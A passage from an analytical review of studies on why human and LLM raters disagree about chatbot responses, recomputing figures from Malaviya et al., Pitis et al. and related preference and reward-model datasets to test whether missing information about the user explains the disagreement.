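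Written reasons are better evidence, because raters can mention the user in them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, with a short explanation for each comparison. A language model sorted 6,618 of these explanations by topic. About 61% mentioned correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity.

These topics describe the responses, not the person asking. The team collected 24,698 explanations but used only one per pair, from a rater whose vote matched the overall result, so the analysis leaves out raters who disagreed. Searching all the explanations for words such as "student" or "beginner" would be a simple first test of whether raters thought about the user, although raters can consider the user without mentioning it.

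The instructions for these comparisons could also have split raters. Raters were to put formatting above clarity, and to prefer "better formatting" when the prompt didn't ask for a particular format. But they were also to penalise unnecessary verbosity, and to choose the shorter response when everything else was equal. One of the worked examples closely resembles the antibiotics pair. It compares a long explanation of photosynthesis, with numbered stages and bullets, with three short paragraphs, and rates the long one slightly better for its style, formatting and extra facts. A rater who followed that example would probably choose the long answer about antibiotics whoever was asking. Another rater might consider the extra detail unnecessary and choose the short one. (Zhang and colleagues' figures for HelpSteer2 come from the separate helpfulness scores, so this conflict cannot explain them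 directly.)

### Splits created by forced choice

Some votes split because raters have to pick a winner. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. In 22% of pairs, the retained votes averaged about zero, for example because two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. The team left these pairs out of training. Some raters wrote that the two responses were equal, even though they had to choose one.

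Three raters who have no preference and choose at random between two responses will split 75% of the time, and four will split 87.5% of the time. A dataset with many close pairs can therefore contain a lot of disagreement between people who, if asked, would have agreed that both responses were fine.

But forced choice can also reveal preferences that scores don't reflect. When two responses had received the same score on the five-point helpfulness scale, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

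Forced choice also cannot explain the 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge. Raters could call a tie, and *ResponseRank* reports that they did so in about 26% of labels. A pair counted as diverging only if it included at least one significant preference, which excludes splits made up entirely of reluctant choices.

### Responses that are acceptable to most people

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice. They used 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions, about subjects such as religion, language and work, with three AI responses to each. For each prompt, three of the 20 participants judged every response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. The instructions were to judge whether each response was acceptable "to you", so participants did not have to judge for an unknown user.

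For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the responses that would lose under a single-winner rule "hidden consensus". They argue that different cultural, historical and regional perspectives can make more than one answer valid. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

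The 79% figure needs a comparison with chance. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 64.9%. Suppose that each of them accepted every response with that probability, whatever it said. The chance $q$ that at least two of three participants accept a given response is

$$q = 0.649^3 + 3 \times 0.649^2 \times 0.351 \approx 0.717$$

and the chance that at least two of the three responses reach that majority is

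$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.805$$

Chance alone would therefore produce about 80.5%, slightly more than the 79.4% in the data. Other results are also close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted more than one response 70.1% of the time, against 71.7% expected. At least two responses had unanimous approval for 21.5% of prompts, against 18.3% expected, a difference of three or four prompts. Participants did not necessarily answer at random, but the 79.4% figure follows from how readily they accepted responses and would be much the same if cultural perspectives had played no part.

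Chua and colleagues considered whether participants were just accepting everything. They found that 71% to 100% of the responses each participant accepted had majority support, and that participants who accepted more responses did no worse on this measure. However, a participant's own vote counts towards the majority, so only one of the other two participants has to accept the same response. If participants accepted responses at random at the same rate, this would happen 88% of the time, and those who accepted more would again do no worse.

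They also report that picking one winner per prompt makes the first response, A, look dominant. A won 57 prompts, against 36 for B and 14 for C, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had no single top response, so these counts depend heavily on how ties are broken. If ties went to the earlier letter, A, B and C would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts even if all three were equally acceptable.

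The participants' reasons are more informative than these counts. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it was balanced and gave realistic options. For another prompt, two participants accepted a response that explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. These reasons are sensible and refer to the responses' content, so at least some of the acceptances were not careless. Chua and colleagues present four such cases as illustrations, so we can't tell how common they were.

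In all four examples, every participant accepted the winning response, so the two people who accepted the losing response had accepted both. The examples show individuals who found two different answers acceptable, rather than two groups favouring different perspectives. If the form had made these individuals choose, they could have voted for different responses while agreeing that both were acceptable.

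## Whether raters agree more when told about the user

If raters disagree because they imagine different users, telling them about the user should make them agree more. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by comparing raters who saw only a query and two responses with raters who also saw details about the user. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with human raters, so the details of its design matter a lot.

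### How the experiment worked

The team started with 3,580 queries from five chatbot benchmarks. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. GPT-4o labelled 76% of the queries as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information (a query could have several labels). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each labelled whether a query needed more context. The experiment used only the 1,881 queries, slightly more than half, that all three labelled as needing it.

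The context took the form of follow-up questions and answers, as if a chatbot had asked for details before replying. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question is whether the user has hypertension, and the answer is yes. A model wrote up to ten questions per query, each with several plausible answers. A question was kept only if all three models rated it important, which left about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. The models' instructions included the antibiotics query as a worked example, with follow-up questions about the user's background in biology, purpose and preferred level of detail.

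To check the contexts, 251 people reviewed those for 154 of the queries. By majority vote, they considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

The experiment had three settings:

- With no context, the chatbots answered the query alone and raters saw only the query and the two responses.
- With context for raters only, the chatbots still answered the query alone, but raters saw the follow-up questions and answers.
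- With context for both, the chatbots also saw the follow-up questions and answers and could adapt their responses.

The middle setting is the best test of the imagined-user hypothesis, because it changes what raters know without changing how the chatbots respond.

Human raters judged 100 examples for each of three pairs of models in each setting. Three people judged every example, for 2,700 ratings in all. The raters came from Prolific, a crowdwork platform, and were mostly in the US and UK. They practised both with and without context, and the team then assigned them to a setting at random. For each example, they chose a response or a tie and explained their choice.

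Five LLM judges did the same task for each pair, across all 1,881 queries. The team drew them from the six models being compared plus Qwen2-72B, and no model judged its own responses. All these models date from 2024, so current LLM judges might respond to context differently.

### How much agreement rose

The table shows the agreement scores in per cent, with the change from the no-context setting in parentheses. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

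| Judges and model pair | No context | Context for raters only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7 | 75.0 (+4.3) | 76.0 (+5.3) |
| Humans: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0 | 71.3 (+5.3) | 74.7 (+8.7*) |
| Humans: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3 | 74.0 (+2.7) | 74.3 (+3.0) |
| LLM judges: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 78.3 (+10.3*) | 74.5 (+6.5*) |
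| LLM judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 74.6 (+10.6*) | 74.9 (+10.9*) |
| LLM judges: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2 | 81.0 (+7.8*) | 75.9 (+2.7*) |

When only the raters received context, human agreement rose for all three pairs, but none of the gains was significant. The only significant gain in human agreement came when the chatbots had also adapted their responses. A summary by Malaviya and colleagues on the website of the research institute Ai2 overstates the human results when it describes a significant improvement of 3 to 10 points for both humans and LLM judges.

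Sample size accounts for some of the difference between the human and LLM judge results. The LLM judges' gain of 2.7 points was significant, while the gain of 5.3 points for humans, who judged far fewer examples, was not.

### Why a score of 70% is close to chance

These scores measure agreement with the most common vote, rather than raw agreement between two raters. Malaviya and colleagues calculated the share of votes that matched the most common vote on each example, then averaged those shares over all examples. Three identical votes score 100% and a two-to-one split scores 67%.

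This measure starts high. Three people flipping coins between two responses will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so their expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75$$

If one vote in ten is a tie and the rest are coin flips, the expected score falls to about 69%, because three raters can give three different answers, which scores 33%. Five LLM judges choosing at random between two responses would also score about 69%, since a three-to-two split scores 60%. The human baselines of 66% to 71% are therefore close to what raters would score by voting at random.

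The paper gives each score in two versions, one excluding ties and one including them, and has probably swapped the labels. The main version, shown in the table above, is labelled as excluding ties, but all nine of its human scores correspond to a whole number of votes out of 300 (the first is 212), as they would if every vote counted. The version labelled as including ties is higher in every case. If the labels are swapped, the human baselines without ties are 73.3%, 67.8% and 74.0%, all below the 75% that coin flips would produce. The gains from giving context only to raters are also a little smaller in that version, at 3.8, 5.1 and 1.5 points.

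The published win rates make it possible to work out how the individual votes fell. Without context, GPT-4o won 40.24% of its comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Flash and lost 48.78%, and 10.98% were ties. Malaviya and colleagues left out examples without a majority, and these percentages fit 33, 40 and 9 examples out of 82. In the other 18, the three raters must have given three different answers. An agreement score of 70.67% then requires 30 unanimous examples and 52 two-to-one splits. The same calculation for every pair gives these totals, each out of 300 examples:

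| Setting | All three raters agreed | Two raters agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 77 | 170 | 53 |
| Context for raters only | 93 | 175 | 32 |
| Context for both | 107 | 161 | 32 |

Giving raters context made unanimous votes somewhat more common and three-way splits much rarer. When raters compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, three-way splits fell from 18 to 7 but unanimous votes rose only from 30 to 32, so for that pair, context mostly reduced three different answers to two.

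These counts also give the raw agreement between two raters, which rose from 45% to 50% when only raters had context, and to 54% when the chatbots had it too. Kappa depends on how many votes were ties, which the paper doesn't report. Assuming the other votes split evenly between the two responses, giving raters context raised kappa from about 0.05 to 0.15 if a tenth of votes were ties, or from about 0.13 to 0.23 if a fifth were. The gain is about 0.1 either way, far less than the rise from 0 to 0.64 in the antibiotics example, where differing guesses about the user caused most of the disagreement.

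The gain in agreement is probably real. Averaged over the three pairs, agreement rose by 4.1 points when only raters had context. The standard error is about 1.7 points if the 300 examples are independent, which they may not be, because different model pairs may have answered the same queries. Each pair had 100 examples, giving a standard error of about 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of this size in any single pair. A new study would need roughly 400 examples per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

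### A larger gain that doesn't hold up

Malaviya and colleagues also report human agreement for only the examples where one response met more of the user's stated needs than the other. When only raters had context, agreement on these examples was between 79% and 82%. This appears to be 9 to 15 points above the baseline, but the baseline figures labelled as human (68.03, 64.00 and 73.22) are identical to the LLM judges' scores without context.

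The same figures appear in the version that Malaviya and colleagues published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in August 2025. Either the baseline comes from the wrong judges or the whole table does. Using the human baselines instead would give gains of about 11 to 13 points, but the comparison would still be unfair because the baselines cover all the examples, while the other figures cover only those in which the two responses clearly differed in how well they met the user's needs. Raters might have agreed more on those examples even without context.

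### Which model won, and what reasons raters gave

Malaviya and colleagues emphasise that context can reverse the ranking of two models. For human raters, this happened only when the models were also given the context before responding. When the responses were written without context, raters preferred the same model in all three pairs whether or not they saw the context themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o by 49% to 40% when raters had no context and by 51% to 41% when they did. When the models had context too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%, and Gemma overtook Jamba.

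A likely explanation is that GPT-4o was better than Gemini 1.5 Flash at following nine extra requirements. That helps when choosing a model, but it doesn't show that raters had been misjudging the original responses. Individual votes could also have changed even where the win rate didn't, since each query had its own invented user and the changes could cancel out.

The LLM judges' majority choice switched in all three pairs even when the responses stayed the same, although Claude and Llama had been almost level to begin with. Ties also fell from 6–8% of their majority verdicts to less than 1%, whereas among humans ties became more common in two of the three pairs. This fits the suggestion by Malaviya and colleagues that LLM judges check whether each stated need is met, so even a small difference decides the vote.

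Judges also gave different reasons when they had context. GPT-4o sorted the reasons into surface ones, such as style, formatting, tone and length, and content ones, such as relevance, correctness and completeness. The share of surface reasons was 5 to 7 points lower with context. At first sight, this is consistent with raters falling back on formatting when they don't know who is asking.

However, the content category included adherence to the context, a reason that raters without context could not give. This addition lowers the share of surface reasons even if raters care about formatting as much as before. The categories also separate complaints that can mean much the same thing. For example, calling the long antibiotics answer too long counts as a surface reason, but calling it too detailed counts as a content reason.

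### What else changed besides knowledge of the user

The team assigned raters to settings at random, so the difference between settings is good evidence that something in the context task raised agreement. It is weaker evidence that knowing about the user raised it, because raters with context also did a different task. Before choosing a response, they went through the follow-up questions one by one and marked whether each response satisfied the answer, which meant about 18 judgements for nine questions. Raters without context went straight to their overall choice.

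A checklist could raise agreement by making raters read both responses closely and giving them the same points to count, which has little to do with imagined users. Without context, one rater may value brevity and another completeness. But once both have marked that response B satisfies seven points and response A only four, they will probably both choose B.

The LLM judges' instructions changed in a similar way. They were asked which response was better when they had no context, but with context they were told to check every follow-up answer and choose the response that "incorporates more of the constraints" and is most relevant and complete. The two sets of judgements were therefore based on different definitions of a better response, and the LLM judges' larger gains may have come only from following the new definition closely.

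Much of the context also described the desired response rather than the person. The follow-up questions could cover length, format, tone and level of detail, as well as the user's expertise, age and location. The models were instructed to provide details that would be easy to check in a response. In the antibiotics example, one possible answer is that the user wants a "basic overview", which is close to an instruction to choose the short response. A rater told instead that the user is a parent in a waiting room would have to work out what such a person needs, and two raters could still reach different conclusions.

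If requests about format and level of detail produced most of the gain, raters may simply have set their own taste aside. Malaviya and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of context or test whether one piece of context would have raised agreement as much as nine.

Inventing the users is less of a problem for measuring agreement, because raters only need to have the same user in mind. But it limits how far the result applies in practice, because developers rarely know nine things about the person who wrote a prompt, and greater agreement about an invented user doesn't show which response the real user would have preferred.

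The practice round could have made the effect look smaller than it is. All raters practised with context, including those who then did the main task without it. Those raters had just seen that a user's circumstances can decide which response is better, so they may have given this more thought than ordinary raters would.

A better experiment would use four groups of raters. One would get no context, one a short description of the user, one a checklist unrelated to the user, and one both the description and the checklist. If the description alone raised agreement, the checklist could not explain the increase. The description should leave out any preferences about length or format, and every group should get the same instruction to judge for the person asking.

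### Whether clearer criteria are enough

Experiments with rubrics, written criteria for judging a response, help show how much a checklist can do by itself. Detailed instructions helped the translation evaluators whom Fleisig and colleagues mention, but results for LLM judges are mixed.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which clearer rubrics raised consensus among LLM judges but not their agreement with humans. Consensus did not detectably change on HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. On USR, a set of dialogue responses, agreement between judges rose by 0.027 on the alpha scale, which was below the preregistered effect size of 0.05 and not significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in agreement with human ratings was significant after correction.

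In the same study, presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement between judges, from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval, a set of text summaries, and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench. This is only weak evidence against the checklist explanation, because general criteria for a good summary leave much more room for interpretation than "the user wants a basic overview" does.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that the effect of editing rubrics depended on the task and the model. Edited rubrics for scoring essays mostly brought GPT's scores closer to human ones. They also made both models tested more consistent with themselves, but edited rubrics for judging whether a response followed instructions did not. The study recommends adding examples and context to rubrics, so it changed several things at once,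 as Malaviya and colleagues did.

Who writes the criteria can matter more than whether raters have any. In *RubricBench* (2026), people comparing pairs of responses picked the correct one 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% of the time with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy was 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with the generated ones. One generated rubric put literal obedience to the prompt above safety, which led to the acceptance of content that broke the rules.

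The first figure measures accuracy, but it also implies a lot of agreement, because two people who are each right on 92% of pairs must make the same choice on at least 84% of them. The study had no group without a rubric, so it can't show how much either kind of rubric helped or hurt. It does show a risk in letting models write the context, as Malaviya and colleagues did.

### Missing context in medical conversations

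The strongest evidence from outside the main experiment is observational. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how often physicians disagreed about whether a chatbot's response met a stated criterion. In most cases, two physicians judged the same response. In a separate process, a group had already labelled the prompts in 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

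Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording. They disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that the evidence didn't settle the question. In a second set of labels, disagreement was also higher when a prompt had too little context (35.3%) than when it had enough (25.8%).

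Medical uncertainty made no difference to disagreement, although it should have raised it if experts simply disagreed more on hard questions. The disagreement seems to come from prompts that leave out information, as the imagined-user hypothesis predicts. For example, one physician who reads a question about a drug dose may assume a healthy adult, while another may allow for a child or a pregnant woman.

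Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. That figure may understate the effect, because it measures how well the labels predict whether a particular case will split. If missing context and ambiguous wording caused the whole difference between the groups, removing them would cut disagreement across the labelled cases from about 19% to 13%, or by nearly a third.

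But nobody tested the effect of adding the missing information to these prompts. Prompts without enough context may also differ from the others in other ways, and the physicians may have judged them on different criteria. For example, it may be harder to judge whether a response asks for the right extra information than whether it recommends emergency care. The label also covers ambiguous wording, which readers can interpret differently even when they have the same patient in mind. And because the physicians judged a single response against a criterion, the result may not apply to choosing between two responses.

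### Raters who know the user and still disagree

Other studies gave every rater some information about the user, so they can't measure its effect. They do show how much disagreement can remain when raters have it.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took facts about real users from their past chatbot conversations. Three raters compared a generic response with one personalised to the user, after seeing the facts that most of them had considered relevant to the prompt. Their preferences agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, whose raters were not given such facts. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but 0.31 is low for raters given the same facts about the user. It may also overstate how much raters would usually agree, because the team chose these three partly for how well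 they agreed on an earlier task.

That earlier task suggests one reason for the disagreement. The raters had to decide whether a fact about the user should affect the response, and agreed with a kappa of only 0.43. So two raters can both know that the person asking about antibiotics is a software developer but disagree about whether this matters. LLM judges agreed more with one another, with a kappa of 0.60, but their agreement with the humans was only 0.30. They considered between 40% and 60% of the facts relevant, while each human chose about 20%. Their shared tendency to treat more of the facts as relevant could also have contributed to their large gains in agreement in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues.

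The raters in *From Feelings to Metrics* all judged coding answers for a stated persona, either a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original prompts, pairs of raters agreed on the better answer 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. When the prompts were rewritten to suit the persona, agreement fell to 40% and kappa to −0.17.

The researchers call the second result inconclusive as evidence that more detail about the user made raters disagree. It comes from only eight comparisons, and the rewritten prompts led to longer answers that raters found harder to judge. The 94% is not a fair estimate either, because the researchers had picked short comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed.

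The ratings of individual qualities show more about which disagreements a persona can resolve. On the original prompts, pairs of raters agreed 98% of the time about which answer had the better tone and style for the persona, but only 49% of the time about which was clearer. Much of the disagreement about clarity came from ties. When both raters picked a winner, they agreed 75% of the time. It seems that raters could infer the right tone from knowing the user was a beginner, but still had to judge for themselves whether a beginner would find one answer clearer than the other.

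## Whether knowing the user changes which response is preferred

When Malaviya and colleagues gave context only to the human raters, the raters agreed slightly more, but the winner stayed the same in all three model pairs. The imagined-user hypothesis predicts more than a rise in agreement. It also predicts that, for some pairs of responses, the better one depends on who is asking, as in the antibiotics example.

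### Pairs designed to reverse

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of response pairs in which the preferred response changes with the context. They call these changes reasonable preference reversals. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and suggest that many preference labels, perhaps most, are not basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

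In one item, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A mentions vitamin C and manganese and traces Hawaiian pizza to Canada in the 1960s. Response B covers sales, menus and supply chains. Each has a context in which it should win, and the dataset gives that context in two forms:

- A criterion states what the response should contain. For A, this is nutritional facts and historical data, and for B, the effect on the food industry.
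- A scenario describes the person asking. For A, this is a high school student writing for a nutrition class, and for B, a student preparing for a business studies competition.

(Neither response is actually a five-paragraph essay. Each is a single paragraph that ends by announcing what the essay will explore.)

GPT-4 Turbo wrote nearly all of this material. The team started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, the model wrote two criteria and a response to satisfy each one. It then kept only the pairs in which each response clearly won under its own criterion and a fair number of people might hold each criterion. Finally, it wrote scenarios that implied the criteria without stating them, and filtered the results again. This left 11,167 pairs, including 1,000 for testing. The researchers checked 100 items of each kind without seeing the labels, and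 chose the labelled response 97% of the time when given the criterion and 95% when given the scenario.

So a short description of the user can reverse a preference. The dataset can't show how often this happens with ordinary pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote these responses so that the preference would reverse. The researchers also didn't have people judge the pairs without context, so it is unclear whether raters would have split over the two pizza essays or mostly chosen the same one. The dataset provides little evidence about formatting, because the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to avoid superficial criteria such as "level of detail" and "simplicity", which excludes much of the difference between the two antibiotics answers.

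### Reward models with and without the context

Every test pair appears under both contexts with opposite labels, so a judge that ignores the context scores about 50%. The table shows how often several models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose correctly, as a percentage.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers (100 items each) | not tested | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
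| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| UltraRM, a 13B reward model | 52 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM, a 7B reward model | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral RM after training on reversal pairs | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

UltraRM and Mistral RM were not specially trained to use context, yet they usually chose correctly when the criterion was added to their input. They did worse when they had to work out from a scenario what the user would need. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 15 points, while the researchers' score fell by only two. The contexts Malaviya and colleagues gave their raters included both kinds of information, and these results suggest that stated requirements are much easier to apply than facts about a person.

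Pitis and colleagues also separate errors in judging for a given user from errors in guessing who the user is. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true gap between the scores of A and B in the actual context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the judge's estimate of it. If the judge assumes the context is $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

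The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even if it knew the context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. In the antibiotics example, the student chose the long answer with probability 0.9 and the phone user with probability 0.1, which correspond to gaps of about 2.2 and −2.2. A judge who understands both users perfectly but assumes the wrong one is off by 4.4, all from the second term. Telling the judge who the user is removes the second term but not the first, which is why the models in the table still made mistakes when they had the scenario.

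This is still hard for more recent reward models when the responses differ in style. In May 2026, Zhou and Li's *RMGAP* tested 24 of them on 1,097 sets of four responses that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which that response would be the best of the four. In a set about armed robbery, a terse, formal response was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

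The best reward model chose correctly in 70% of pairs and picked the best of the four responses 49% of the time. A model that ignored the prompt would have scored 50% and 25%. Some of the errors may come from bad labels, since language models did most of the quality control and the researchers inspected only a fifth of the sets by hand. But if the labels are mostly right, a reward model that correctly prefers a long answer for one user will often also prefer it for another user who asked for a short one.

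### How much is predictable without knowing the user

A judge that ignores context gets half of these pairs wrong only because the researchers designed the pairs that way. On other data, reward models do fairly well without any information about the user.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the particular user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash was given this list when it wrote the preferred response, and was told to avoid the listed points when it wrote the rejected one. Without any information about the user, most reward models picked the preferred response between 60% and 72% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash itself did best, scoring between 72% and 76% depending on the subject. When it was given the list, it scored 98% or 99%.

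A model that knew the answer for half the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 75%, so that score doesn't mean a model can predict three-quarters of preferences. Even half may overstate how many preferences a model can predict without knowing the user, because of how Ma and colleagues made the rejected responses. Almost anybody would want many of the points a user wants. In their example, a question about a problem at work, one listed point was communication with the user's supervisor. The preferred response encouraged a conversation with the supervisor and the rejected one turned to narrow technical matters, so a reward model could pick the better one without a profile of the user.

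Ma and colleagues say the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user, but their own human ratings cast some doubt on this. On a five-point scale, annotators gave preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.97 for helpfulness, and rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. Relevance showed a similar gap. (The same annotators also scored how well each response covered the user's points, which may have influenced their other ratings.)

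Simple classifiers could also tell preferred responses from rejected ones by style, with 61% to 65% accuracy, using only features such as sentence length or the frequency of common words. Unlike the reward models, however, these classifiers had trained on examples from the benchmark. The reward models' accuracy also barely changed when another language model reworded every response, so they probably weren't relying on wording alone.

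Votes from Chatbot Arena give a less artificial estimate, because visitors to the site compare answers to their own prompts. Pitis and colleagues tested reward models on 1,000 of these votes, excluding ties. Without context, the best models matched 77% or 78% of votes. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, the same models gained only one or two percentage points. When GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which response had won, the models matched 86% to 91% of votes, but a context written this way can reveal the vote. Neither result shows how much a reward model would gain from real information about the visitor.

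### When people judge answers to their own questions

The October 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used real information about users. Its 87 participants created profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and added recent events from their lives. For each of the participants' past queries, the researchers retrieved nine of these "memories" and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one response with them and another without. Participants chose the response they would rather receive, or called a tie.

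Each participant's pairs came from a pool of about 100 queries. An LLM picked the 15 where the memories changed the response most substantially, so the results don't describe the many queries for which memories would hardly matter.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Preferred the response with memories | Preferred the response without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
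| Use memories where relevant (the ordinary prompt) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the ordinary prompt, giving the chatbots more information about users did not, overall, help them write responses that users preferred. The result depended heavily on the model. With that prompt, participants preferred Claude's responses with memories to those without by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini's responses without memories by 60% to 31%.

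Two examples show how this could happen. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The memories included a plan to watch a Spider-Man trilogy, so the response that used them could suggest one film a night, while the other had to ask what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the response with memories. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The response with memories blocked out 12:00 to 2:00 because this person is most productive around noon, but the participant thought the response without memories was much better. Neither participant gave a reason.

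The study varied what the chatbot knew about the user but left the rater's knowledge unchanged, so these results don't show that knowing the user matters little to preferences. Participants already knew their own jobs, plans and tastes, and never had to imagine a user. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to show the same pairs to outside raters, tell only some of them about the participant, and see which group more often chose the response the participant preferred. The study included a version of this test that used machines as the outside raters.

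### Machines as outside raters

The researchers compared automatic evaluators' choices with participants' choices on 291 pairs where the participant had called one response much better. Always choosing the response without memories would have matched 55.0% of the participants' choices.

| Evaluator | Matched the participant | Chose the response with memories |
|---|---|---|
| Participants themselves | – | 45.0% |
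| Skywork reward model, without the memories | 58.8% | 19.6% |
| Skywork reward model, with the memories | 52.9% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as a direct judge, with the memories | 58.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with written criteria and the memories | 59.6% | not reported |
| Model fitted to other participants' choices | 72.8% | not reported |

(The paper's introduction attributes the 59.6% to the direct judge, but its results give that judge 58.1%. The 67.2% comes from a version that judged each pair in both orders, which was about equally accurate.)

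With 291 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy figure is nearly three points, so neither GPT-5.2 nor Skywork clearly beat the 55% baseline. Skywork's results are the most interesting because the responses stayed the same and only the information it had about the user changed. When given nine facts about the user, it went from mostly rejecting the responses with memories to mostly choosing them, but it became no better at predicting what the user wanted. Context about the user can therefore change a judge's choices without bringing them closer to the user's own. Researchers would miss this if they only checked whether context changed raters' choices.

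The fitted model did better. The researchers used a language model to propose features that might explain some participants' choices, then fitted a logistic regression to weight 12 features. It predicted 72.8% of other participants' choices, though that accuracy is partly due to differences between the chatbots. The published figures imply that always choosing the response without memories for Gemini, and the response with them for GPT and Claude, would match 64% of choices. That rule benefits from hindsight, but it is a harder baseline to beat than 55%.

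The features also help show what users cared about. Nine of them describe the responses, such as their length and headings, and those nine alone gave 67.0% accuracy. Adding three about memory, such as whether the response's assumptions about the user were justified, raised this to 72.8%. Headings had the largest weight. When the other features were equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of extra headings in a response nearly doubled the odds that the participant preferred it.

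These raters were the users, so their preference for headings is evidence that missing user context doesn't explain every such preference. They may have liked headings, or headings may have occurred alongside some other quality that the features didn't capture. The weights come from a single fit to all 291 pairs, and the participants didn't say why they chose each response.

### Having context and having the relevant context

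Skywork may have done badly partly because most of the memories it received about the user were irrelevant. The study retrieved memories by how similar their text was to the query, and the nine retrieved for the question about films included a smokehouse dinner and a cricket match. Zhang and colleagues found in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026) that text similarity was a poor guide to which facts people considered relevant. LLM judges were better, but they marked 40% to 60% of facts as relevant, while human raters marked about 20%.

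Most human raters considered between 63% and 73% of the LLM judges' selections irrelevant. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the answer could "connect to creative processes". Training that model on human judgements reduced its share of irrelevant selections from 73% to 39%. Like the LLM judges, the human raters were not the user, who might have disagreed with them about what was relevant.

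Even when Zhang and colleagues gave chatbots only the facts that most raters had considered relevant, human raters judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than generic ones.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, measured more directly how much irrelevant facts lower a judge's accuracy. Each of their user profiles combined about 200 statements of a person's values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, with four style preferences. The best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when given only the statements relevant to a pair, but less than 75% of the time when given the full profile. The 99% is partly due to selection, because the team kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given just the relevant statements. But selection doesn't explain the drop of about 25 points when the rest of the profile was added.

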